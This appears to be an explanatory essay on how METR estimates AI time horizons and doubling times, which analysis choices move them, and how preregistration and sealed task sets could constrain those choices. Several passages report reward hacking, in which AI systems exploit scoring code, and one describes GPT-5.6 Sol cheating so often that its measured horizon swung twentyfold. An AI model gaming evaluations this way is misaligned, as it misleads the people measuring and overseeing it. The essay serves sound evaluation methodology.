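# Preregistered analysis plans and held-out tasks for measuring AI capability trends

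## What is a capability trend estimate, and what could be fixed in advance?

A capability trend estimate is an estimate of how fast the performance of AI systems changes over time. Researchers base these estimates on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is rarely useful for long, because systems fail almost all of its tasks when it is new and later score close to the maximum. Tracking progress over many years therefore requires a scale that covers both easy and hard tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, merges many benchmarks into one index and reports points gained per year. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, measures tasks by how long they take people. Its main result is a doubling time, which is how long it takes for the length of tasks that leading systems can finish to double.

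Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart with helping to start advocacy for a slowdown in AI development, including by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders. They also point out that the chart's vertical axis shows a statistical estimate, unlike a reading of carbon dioxide in the air. The estimate depends on a long series of decisions about tasks, people, software and curves, and METR makes nearly all of them.

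### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, starts with 170 tasks, most from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to hold a password, given only their names. A one-minute task is to find a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a 56-minute task, the worker studies example files and writes a script that converts data from one format to another. In an eight-hour task, the worker speeds up a trading program by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. Each task comes with written instructions, any starting files it needs, and code that scores the result.

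METR decides which tasks go on the list, and the list changes. In January 2026 it introduced a suite called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, for a total of 228. It acknowledged making these changes "without having a rigid selection criteria".

METR also pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. They have the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and earn bonuses for success and for speed. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. David Rein of METR told Filan (2026), in *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR chose this average because some people take far longer than others and it did not want them to dominate the figure. METR leaves out failed attempts. Rein granted that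 a failure is also evidence of difficulty, and that survival analysis, a technique from medical statistics, could use it, but only with more attempts per task than METR has. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR usually has about four. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR has no usable set of timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

So METR decides who counts as skilled, how to count failed attempts, which average to use, and when an estimated time can replace a measured one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with other treatments of the human times. The horizons changed considerably, but the doubling times changed by less than 10%.

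The AI systems then attempt the same tasks. A language model cannot open files or run programs by itself, so METR places it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current estimates, describes the procedure. Staff try a new system on a small development set of tasks, where they choose the scaffold and fix spurious failures, before running it six times on each task in the larger test set. Each run is scored as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass threshold at human level, so partial progress usually does not count. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which a system gets points by exploiting the scoring code, and re-score the runs where they find it.

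At this stage METR has to use judgement to choose the scaffold, computing budget and threshold, and to decide how to treat each suspicious run. Before that, it has to pick which systems to measure. Its staff say they have limited capacity, and after the May 2026 update their page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent systems without a time horizon estimate.

METR now has, for each system, a column of passes and fails beside a column of human times. Systems mostly pass the short tasks and fail the long ones. To summarise the pattern METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

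p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p is the probability that the system succeeds at it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are natural. The fit estimates h and β separately for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

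The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, σ(x) = 0.8 requires x = log 4. Putting β(log h − log t) = log 4 and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

A system with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 60 × 1/4 = 15 minutes. The curve predicts success on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. With a steeper slope, β = 2, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, while the 50% horizon would still be 60 minutes. The β = 1 example is close to what Kwa and colleagues estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

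Here "half" is an average over tasks, and the success rate on any single task can be different. METR reports that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian formally define the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, for the time horizon. Among tasks of human length t in some population, the system will succeed on some share of attempts, and the 50% time horizon is the t at which this share drops to one half. This definition doesn't require a logistic curve. METR chose the curve, the weights (each task in a family of similar tasks counts in proportion to one over the square root of the family's size), and the strength of the regularization, a penalty that keeps the curve from fitting noise. Nguyen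 and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty, and their model predicts held-back results better than METR's.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

One horizon is a level. A rate takes at least two. Suppose one system has horizon h₁ and another, released Δt later, has horizon h₂. If growth is exponential with doubling time T, then h₂ = h₁ · 2^(Δt/T), and rearranging gives

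T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(h₂/h₁)

On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold rise in 29 months. The natural logarithm of 61 is about 4.11, so the doubling time T is 29 × 0.693 / 4.11, or 4.9 months.

METR plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by least squares. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. For 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues got 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. They calculated the interval by repeating the estimate 10,000 times on resampled task families, tasks and runs. It therefore covers chance variation in the tasks and runs, but not the effect of different analysis choices, which the paper examines separately for a handful of settings.

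In this last step, METR decides which systems to include in the trend line, what year the line starts in, and whether a straight line is the right shape. Changing only the starting year shortens the January 2026 doubling-time estimate from 196 days (since 2019) to 131 (since 2023) or 89 (since 2024).

These differences matter more than an error in any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, systems would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. A true doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years to the wait, while a horizon half as long for o1 would add 0.6 years.

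METR's decisions have not become easier. It now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable on its current suite. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### What a group could fix before the data exist

METR can make most of these decisions after seeing the results. Even a team acting in good faith that expects a doubling time of seven months will probably look harder for bugs if it gets four than if it gets seven, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones that agree with its expectation. Parts of METR's procedure already guard against this. Kwa and colleagues wrote their shortest tasks before seeing any AI attempt them, and developed the prompt on a separate set of tasks.

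A measuring group could go further with a written plan, frozen code and sealed tasks.

The written plan is the oldest of these devices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) defines preregistration as publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before collecting data. The analysis plan fixes how the group will select, score, model and report its data. For a time horizon, it would fix which systems count, how to treat failed human attempts, how to test for reward hacking, which year the trend line starts and which figure is the headline. The word "hypotheses" fits this work a little awkwardly, since METR is estimating a rate and not testing a yes-or-no claim. The core of a plan for an estimate is the estimand, the quantity to be estimated.

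A written plan can still leave details open, so two analysts can both follow the instruction "fit a regularized logistic regression" and get different horizons. Fixed analysis code, a program that the group freezes before the results arrive, settles the remaining details: the weights, the strength of the penalty, and the software's default settings. Freezing the code also locks in any mistakes. In March 2026 METR corrected a regularization error that had affected its published measurements. Under a freeze, that correction would have counted as a deviation, a departure from the registered plan that the group may make but must declare, preferably with the figures from before and after. METR publishes its code and raw data, so outsiders could reanalyse them, but freezing the code would also constrain METR itself when it first sees the numbers. Only the written plan can constrain the reviewers,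 who re-score suspicious runs before the data enter the program.

Sealing the tasks would fix the suite in advance. Held-out tasks are those a group keeps from developers, or from the people who build the analysis, until the test. METR withholds most of its tasks so that AI systems do not train on them. The tasks are held out in that sense, but they are not sealed, because METR can revise the suite after seeing how earlier systems did on it. To seal a task set, a group would lock its instructions, scoring code and human times before the systems to be tested are final. Additions and removals like those of January 2026 would then have to wait for a new, separately labelled set.

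A hash commitment lets a group keep its test tasks private and still show later that they have not changed. The group runs the task file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters (64 for SHA-256, a common one). The same file always produces the same string, changing even one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches the first one's string. The group publishes the string on a known date and releases the tasks when the test is over. Anyone can then compute the string again and compare.

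This depends on a sound hash function. Rein mentioned to Filan that one of METR's tasks is to find two inputs with the same fingerprint under a modified form of MD5, an older function for which attacks are known. No fingerprint can show who has read the tasks in the meantime, or whether the group filed ten different plans and will later reveal the most flattering one. A public register that lists every commitment is a better safeguard against the second problem. Hashes can also identify the AI system tested. Vaccaro's template for preregistering experiments has researchers give the hash of the exact saved version when they test a model whose weights are public.

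### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

An analysis is confirmatory when it tests a claim that the researchers fixed before they saw the data, and exploratory when they search the data for claims worth testing. Both can use the same calculations, but a positive result from an exploratory analysis is weaker evidence, because data that suggested a pattern will tend to fit it.

Kwa and colleagues noticed in March 2025 that growth might have sped up from 2024 onwards, but this was an exploratory finding based on six systems. For a confirmatory test, METR could then have registered a threshold, such as a doubling time under 150 days for the next year's leading systems on an unchanged task suite. The 89-day estimate of January 2026 falls between an exploratory and a confirmatory result. It includes systems released after the observation but also some that prompted it, and METR had revised the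 tasks in the meantime.

AI researchers can wait for new data more easily than most researchers, because the next system is seldom more than a few months away. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses this to guard against p-hacking, which is trying one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. The researchers ran their protocol on 14 existing models, registered it with a timestamp, and specified that mid-tier conversational models released later by four named providers would be eligible. They used the first to appear, Grok 4.20, for their confirmatory test and labelled the analyses of five later models exploratory. None of the six models existed at the time of registration, so the researchers could not have seen the results beforehand.

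### Where the idea comes from

Clinical trials have long had to be registered, and ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register that opened in 2000, now has more than half a million entries. Psychology and behavioural economics took up the practice later, after the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings did not hold up when other teams repeated the work. In the best-known count, which the Open Science Collaboration published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. Vaccaro traces much of this to "researcher degrees of freedom", the many defensible choices about exclusions, stopping points and models that can lead an honest researcher to a positive finding. Preregistration became one of the most widely endorsed remedies, and early comparisons suggest that preregistered studies report smaller effects.

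Machine learning has its own safeguard, the held-out test set, which contains examples that developers do not use while building a system. Vaccaro argues that a fixed test set and a standard metric leave a researcher little to adjust. Experiments on people leave far more to adjust, but their expense discourages researchers from trying every variant. She sees the greatest danger when researchers have many choices and experiments are easy to repeat.

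The original task suite for measuring time horizons took over 800 human attempts and 2,529 hours of work, which nobody repeats just to get a better result. But once the results are in a file, anyone can easily refit the curve with a different weight or start the trend line in a different year.

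## How far can the measuring group's choices move the trend?

METR and several outsiders have refitted the data in this way and found changes ranging from a few per cent to a factor of more than 20. But a choice that greatly changes one system's time horizon may barely change the doubling time.

### When a choice reaches the doubling time

The doubling time depends on the ratio between horizons. If a choice raises every horizon by 25%, the ratio stays the same, and so does the doubling time. On METR's logarithmic chart the whole line moves up and keeps its slope. The slope changes when a choice moves recent systems by a different factor from older ones. If it multiplies the later of two horizons by c and leaves the earlier one alone, the doubling time becomes

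T = Δt · ln 2 / (ln(h₂/h₁) + ln c)

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a horizon of 60 minutes on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and its Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), released 346 days later, has a horizon of 719 minutes. These give a doubling time of about 97 days. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and an analyst could reasonably count only the private ones. That lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 431 minutes, so c is 0.6, and the doubling time becomes about 122 days.

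This is only an illustration, because it uses two systems where METR fits a line through many, and because the 60-minute figure predates METR's March 2026 correction while the other two figures come after it. With ten systems spaced evenly over the same period, nine of them exactly on the 97-day line, the same cut to the last one would lengthen the doubling time to about 107 days. The effect also shrinks over a longer period. Measured from GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the cut lengthens the doubling time from 138 days to 153, an 11% change instead of 26%. Analysis choices therefore matter most for trends over a year or two, the kind people cite when they claim that progress has sped up.

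### The success curve

The most detailed measurements come from *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 METR note by Alex Barry, a statistician who works with the organisation. He wrote it after METR found the regularization error, in which the fitting program subtracted a penalty of β² from the measure of fit and made every curve a little shallower than the data warranted.

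A shallower curve raises the estimated 50% horizon of a strong system and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose a strong system passes 80% of two-hour tasks, and the suite has few harder tasks to show where its success rate falls. Rearranging the formula for the 80% horizon gives h = 2 hours × 4^(1/β), so the 50% horizon is 8 hours when β = 1 and 11.3 hours when β = 0.8. For a weak system, most of the evidence comes from tasks longer than its horizon. If it passes 20% of eight-minute tasks, then h = 8 minutes ÷ 4^(1/β), which is 2 minutes when β = 1 and 1.4 minutes when β = 0.8. The penalty therefore raised the newest horizons and lowered the oldest, and both errors made progress look faster. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. In the two-system illustration, a 20% cut to the later system's horizon lengthens the doubling time by about eight days.

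Barry then asked whether the logistic curve itself was distorting the results. It predicts that a strong system will almost never fail a very short task, yet strong systems occasionally do. A failure with a predicted chance of one in a thousand lowers the log-likelihood (the measure of fit) by 6.9 points, ten times as much as a failure at even odds. These failures therefore flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To show the size of the effect, he changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

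He tried about ten replacements. Some kept the logistic curve but capped success at 99.5% or gave all systems the same slope. Others used curves with thicker tails, and a few smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for Opus 4.6 changed the most because it is closest to the end of the suite, where few tasks constrain the curve.

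Predictive accuracy doesn't settle which curve to use. Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted each curve, and checked its predictions on the missing family. The logistic curve with one shared slope did best, and his figures imply that it puts Opus 4.6 at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes. But METR's corrected curve and several others predicted nearly as well, so an analyst who had to choose before seeing the data could have defended any of them.

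The trend can also depend on whether the headline success rate is 50% or 80%. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. In the comments below it, one reader pointed out that Opus 4.6 looked exceptional on the 50% chart but ordinary on the 80% chart, where it lay on a straight line through OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2. The reader judged this by eye from a few points, but it fits Barry's finding that flat curves inflate the newest 50% horizons and depress the 80% ones. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter fit, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check. A system that gets better at the hardest tasks can even end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its curve flattens.

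### Which tasks count

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, larger than any modelling decision. About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and the suite may happen to overrepresent one subject at any given length. When METR resamples the suite, the time horizon estimates often move by a factor of two in either direction.

The private-task comparison shows that a few tasks can substantially change a system's measured horizon. Removing the public tasks changes most systems' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a public set of machine learning engineering problems. On one of these, which involves training a small chat model, the pass rate rose from zero with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to 100% with Opus 4.6. On two others, it rose from a quarter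 to 100% and 86%.

That pattern would be worrying if Anthropic had trained on the tasks. The company told METR that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, so Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, leaving out the public tasks removes real evidence of ability, but keeping them means that five problems of one type account for almost five hours of the horizon. METR could have justified either choice in advance.

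Only 14 of the 170 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range the leading systems of 2025 were moving through. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed around 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours and none on the six tasks of two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The curve averaged these results into a horizon of 59 minutes. If two or three of those six tasks had been software problems that the model could solve, the same model would have had a higher estimate. The topics of most of the tasks are also public, so a developer could raise its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

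Changing the kind of task can change the trend's slope as well as its level. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software tasks with working times estimated by people, and found a doubling time of under 3 months, compared with about 7 months on METR's own tasks. They still concluded in March 2025 that their results were not especially sensitive to the choice of tasks or models, which was a fair reading within their own suite.

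Outside software, the differences in level can be much larger. A January 2026 METR note on the limitations of time horizons, by one of the original paper's main authors, reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where the system has to read a screen.

A program or a reviewer can also score every task in these suites as a pass or a fail, and none of the resampling can vary that. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that this selects for clear-cut work. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data released by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of task AI could handle at 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This directly concerns the slope, but it covers only a few months, and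 people may hand over harder work as systems improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. Naam's comparison is better evidence that METR's trend does not transfer to everyday work than that METR has mismeasured its own tasks.

### How long the tasks take people

The conventions for measuring how long tasks take humans mostly affect the level of the trend rather than its growth rate. According to METR's January note, different reasonable conventions could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Taking the ordinary average of several people's times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the average task time by about 25%. Hiring the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would shorten it. METR leaves out failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

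ErnestScribbler estimated that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moves them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times barely change, because both effects shift the horizons of old and new systems by similar proportions.

That leaves errors that grow with task length. If the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the fastest workers, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and METR is understating the horizons of the newest systems and the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. The recorded times could also be too long, which would have the opposite effect. Only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times. The rest rely on estimates, and Barry found that one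 estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four.

METR's January note responds that the tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, so an error correlated with length would hardly change the doubling time. The arithmetic supports this for the long-run trend. If recorded times drift gradually from correct for the shortest tasks to twice the true value for the longest, they exaggerate growth, measured in doublings, by ln 2 / ln 10,000, or about 8%. But the note also credits Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, with the objection that a bias in only the long tasks could still distort the acceleration of 2025. In the illustration, if tasks of about an hour have correct times and tasks of about 12 hours have recorded times twice the true value, Opus 4.6's true horizon is 6 hours, and the doubling time is 134 days instead of 97.

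Random errors in the task times cause a similar distortion. A disproportionate number of the longest recorded times will be overestimates, because an overestimate can push a task to the top of the list. Barry tested this by capping every task at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. He also used a method called SIMEX, in which the analyst adds noise to the data in steps, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates back to data with no noise. SIMEX lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes but barely changed those of models before Opus 4.5. A correction that lowers recent horizons more than earlier ones would lengthen the doubling time. Barry trusts SIMEX least of all his checks. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

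### Cheating and test software

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the two larger estimates depend on extending the fitted curve into a range with no data.

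Anyone who estimates a trend from 2025 to mid-2026 has to choose one of these figures or leave the model out. Re-scoring the runs that cheat made little difference when they were rare, but it determines the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scoring such a run as a fail is reasonable because the model did not complete the task. However, the model might have completed it honestly if the shortcut had been closed, in which case a fail understates its ability.

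The test software can matter as much. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people solve easily. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the first score as the one to compare with other models, but a reader who wants to know what the model can do at its best might prefer the second. A trend that uses standard software for early models and tailored software for later ones mixes improvements in the models with improvements in the software.

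METR changed its own software when it introduced the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. It attributes only a relatively small part of the shifts in horizons that followed to the new software, and most of them to the changed tasks and to chance.

### Where the line starts and which systems are on it

METR's doubling time is 196 days for a trend line that starts in 2019, 131 days for one that starts in 2023 and 89 days for one that starts in 2024. These are 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold increases per year. All three come from the same suite and fitting method, and no modelling choice in Barry's note changes the slope this much.

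A later start is easy to justify if the rate of progress changed, since an average over the whole period would then describe neither part well. But it leaves fewer systems to fit, all of them at the end of the scale where saturation, long-task estimates and flat curves cause the most problems. A long window has weaknesses too. METR argued in its January note that it makes no real difference to the slope whether the horizon of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is half a second or three seconds. But in a two-point calculation from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time is 172 days with the first figure and 215 with the second. The difference would be smaller for a line fitted through all the systems in between, but not trivial.

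The choice of window matters a great deal for forecasts. When Kwa and colleagues fitted only the 2024 and 2025 systems, the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks came about two and a half years earlier. Later estimates have stayed near the fast end. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on METR's November 2026 update, cites the technology news site The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That is close to the illustration's result, and saturation is a less likely explanation for it because the updated suite has longer tasks. The longer tasks don't rule out other distortions, such as errors in the estimated times of long tasks.

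A group also has to decide which systems to include in the trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look like an acceleration.

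The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with only public models, with only the Opus models, and with only the largest model family of each period. The last version suggested instead that performance jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and then grew at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Whether to draw a jump is a choice about the shape of the trend, and drawing one leaves less of the improvement to be explained by the slope. Outsiders cannot take the comparison much further because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

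### Do the choices stay inside the error bars?

Barry concludes that reasonable changes to the model mostly lower recent 50% horizons but keep them within the confidence intervals, and that task selection matters more than analysis. One way to test this is to keep Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and change only the figure for Opus 4.6, as in the illustration. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

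| Choice for Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of METR's interval | 66 h | 57 days |
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min | 97 days |
| One slope for all systems | about 8 h 20 min | 113 days |
| Correction for noise in task times | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 143 days |
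| Lower limit of METR's interval | 5 h | 149 days |

As Barry says, every alternative falls inside the interval, though the last combination only just does. But the interval is so wide, with an upper limit 13 times the lower one, that falling inside it means little. Lee quotes a post in which David Rein of METR warned readers about the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

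Chance variation in the tasks and runs, which the interval covers, could move the estimates either way, but the analysis choices in the table all lower the newest model's estimate. They leave older models' estimates roughly unchanged, so adding more systems to the trend line would not cancel the effect. METR's default is near the top of the range of defensible answers for its newest models. Nothing suggests that METR intended this, since it chose the method in 2025, when most of these choices made little difference. They began to matter as the suite ran out of hard tasks, so a robustness check from 2025 is weak evidence about a trend that ends in 2026.

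Barry's conclusion that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis holds for the choices he examined, which all concern a single system's horizon. He did not examine the starting year or how cheating is scored. The starting year affects the slope more than anything in his note does, and changing it moves METR's doubling time well outside the interval of 171 to 249 days that Kwa and colleagues gave for the full period. For GPT-5.6 Sol, how cheating is scored matters more than the choice of tasks.

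METR's intervals also assume that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line, but three other curves fit the Time Horizon 1.1 results about as well. Two of them bend upwards and one levels off. All four predict individual passes and fails with a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) of about 0.067. However, their forecasts differ. Under the curve that levels off, AI systems almost never reach tasks of a month, while under the other three they do so at different dates.

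A measuring group that registers a straight line in advance will get one doubling time without testing whether growth follows that line. Forecasts can depend heavily on the shape of growth. METR's January note cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a single parameter sets how quickly the doubling time shrinks. There is little data to estimate that parameter, and changing it moves the predicted arrival of an AI system that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

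## What has preregistration achieved in medicine, psychology and economics?

METR can choose among four growth curves because all four fit its data about equally well. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have faced similar choices for much longer, and some have measured what changes when researchers choose their analyses in advance. Most of their evidence concerns tests of whether an effect exists at all, because false positives are easier to count than small errors in an estimated rate.

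### Why a late choice produces errors

A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so where there is no effect, 5% of studies will produce a false positive by chance. This 5% rate holds only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

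Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated what happens when that condition fails. They generated 15,000 sets of random data containing no effect and let an imaginary researcher make some common choices in collecting and analyzing data. For instance, the researcher could measure two related outcomes and test each one and their average, or start with 20 people per group and add ten more per group if the first result was not significant.

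| What the researcher may decide after seeing the data | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to control for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome and group size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, group size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

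A researcher who ran k independent tests and reported the best one would have a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.95^k. The rate in the last row matches that of about 18 such tests, although each of the four choices looks minor.

Simmons and colleagues had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. According to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04). The team used standard analysis methods and reported nothing untrue, but left out the choices that led to the result.

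The simulation shows how many false positives these freedoms can produce, but it doesn't measure how many psychologists have published. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many later articles cited the 2011 paper as if it had measured the actual rate. There is some evidence that researchers use these freedoms. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at interim results before deciding whether to collect more data. Estimating a false-positive rate from that survey would also require knowing how often the hypotheses were true.

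Data-dependent choices can invalidate a p-value even when a researcher runs only one test. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of decisions about exclusions, categories and comparisons. Preregistration fixes φ before y exists. Fishing means computing T for many values of φ and reporting the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), using decisions that are reasonable given the data but would have been different, and just as reasonable, given other data. These researchers can truthfully deny having tried several analyses, but their p-values are still wrong because a p-value depends on what they would have done with other data.

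*The garden of forking paths* discusses a study which reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another team, publishing in the same journal in the same year on how fertility affects voting, used days 7 to 14 and compared them with days 17 to 25. Each team could defend its rule, and each found a significant result with it. A forking path need not involve the outcome of interest. Rubin (2017), discussing the same paper, describes a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire because it makes the answers in that sample less consistent. With another sample from the same population, the researcher might have kept it.

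Choosing an analysis after seeing the results similarly distorts an estimate such as a doubling time. Suppose five analyses give independent, unbiased and equally precise estimates of a growth rate, and a group reports the fastest. A 95% interval around an estimate picked in advance contains the true rate 95% of the time, but the interval around the highest of the five contains it only 0.975^5, or 88%, of the time. When that interval misses, the true rate is nearly always below it. In practice the effect would be smaller, because estimates from five analyses of one dataset are highly correlated.

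### Fewer positive results

If late choices inflate success rates, making researchers choose early should lower them. Evidence for this comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. These were the trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012 that met the study's criteria. Investigators had preregistered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 and all 25 of the later ones. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome, the main measure a trial is designed to test, in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%) and 2 of the 25 later ones (8%).

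Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular outcome that the investigators had not declared as primary. If investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome are among the 12. That is close to the rate before 2000. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the drop itself, because it comes from within the registered trials.

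The drop may have causes other than registration. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparisons, because trials used a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64%). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved and left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the trials, and journals had tightened their rules on reporting.

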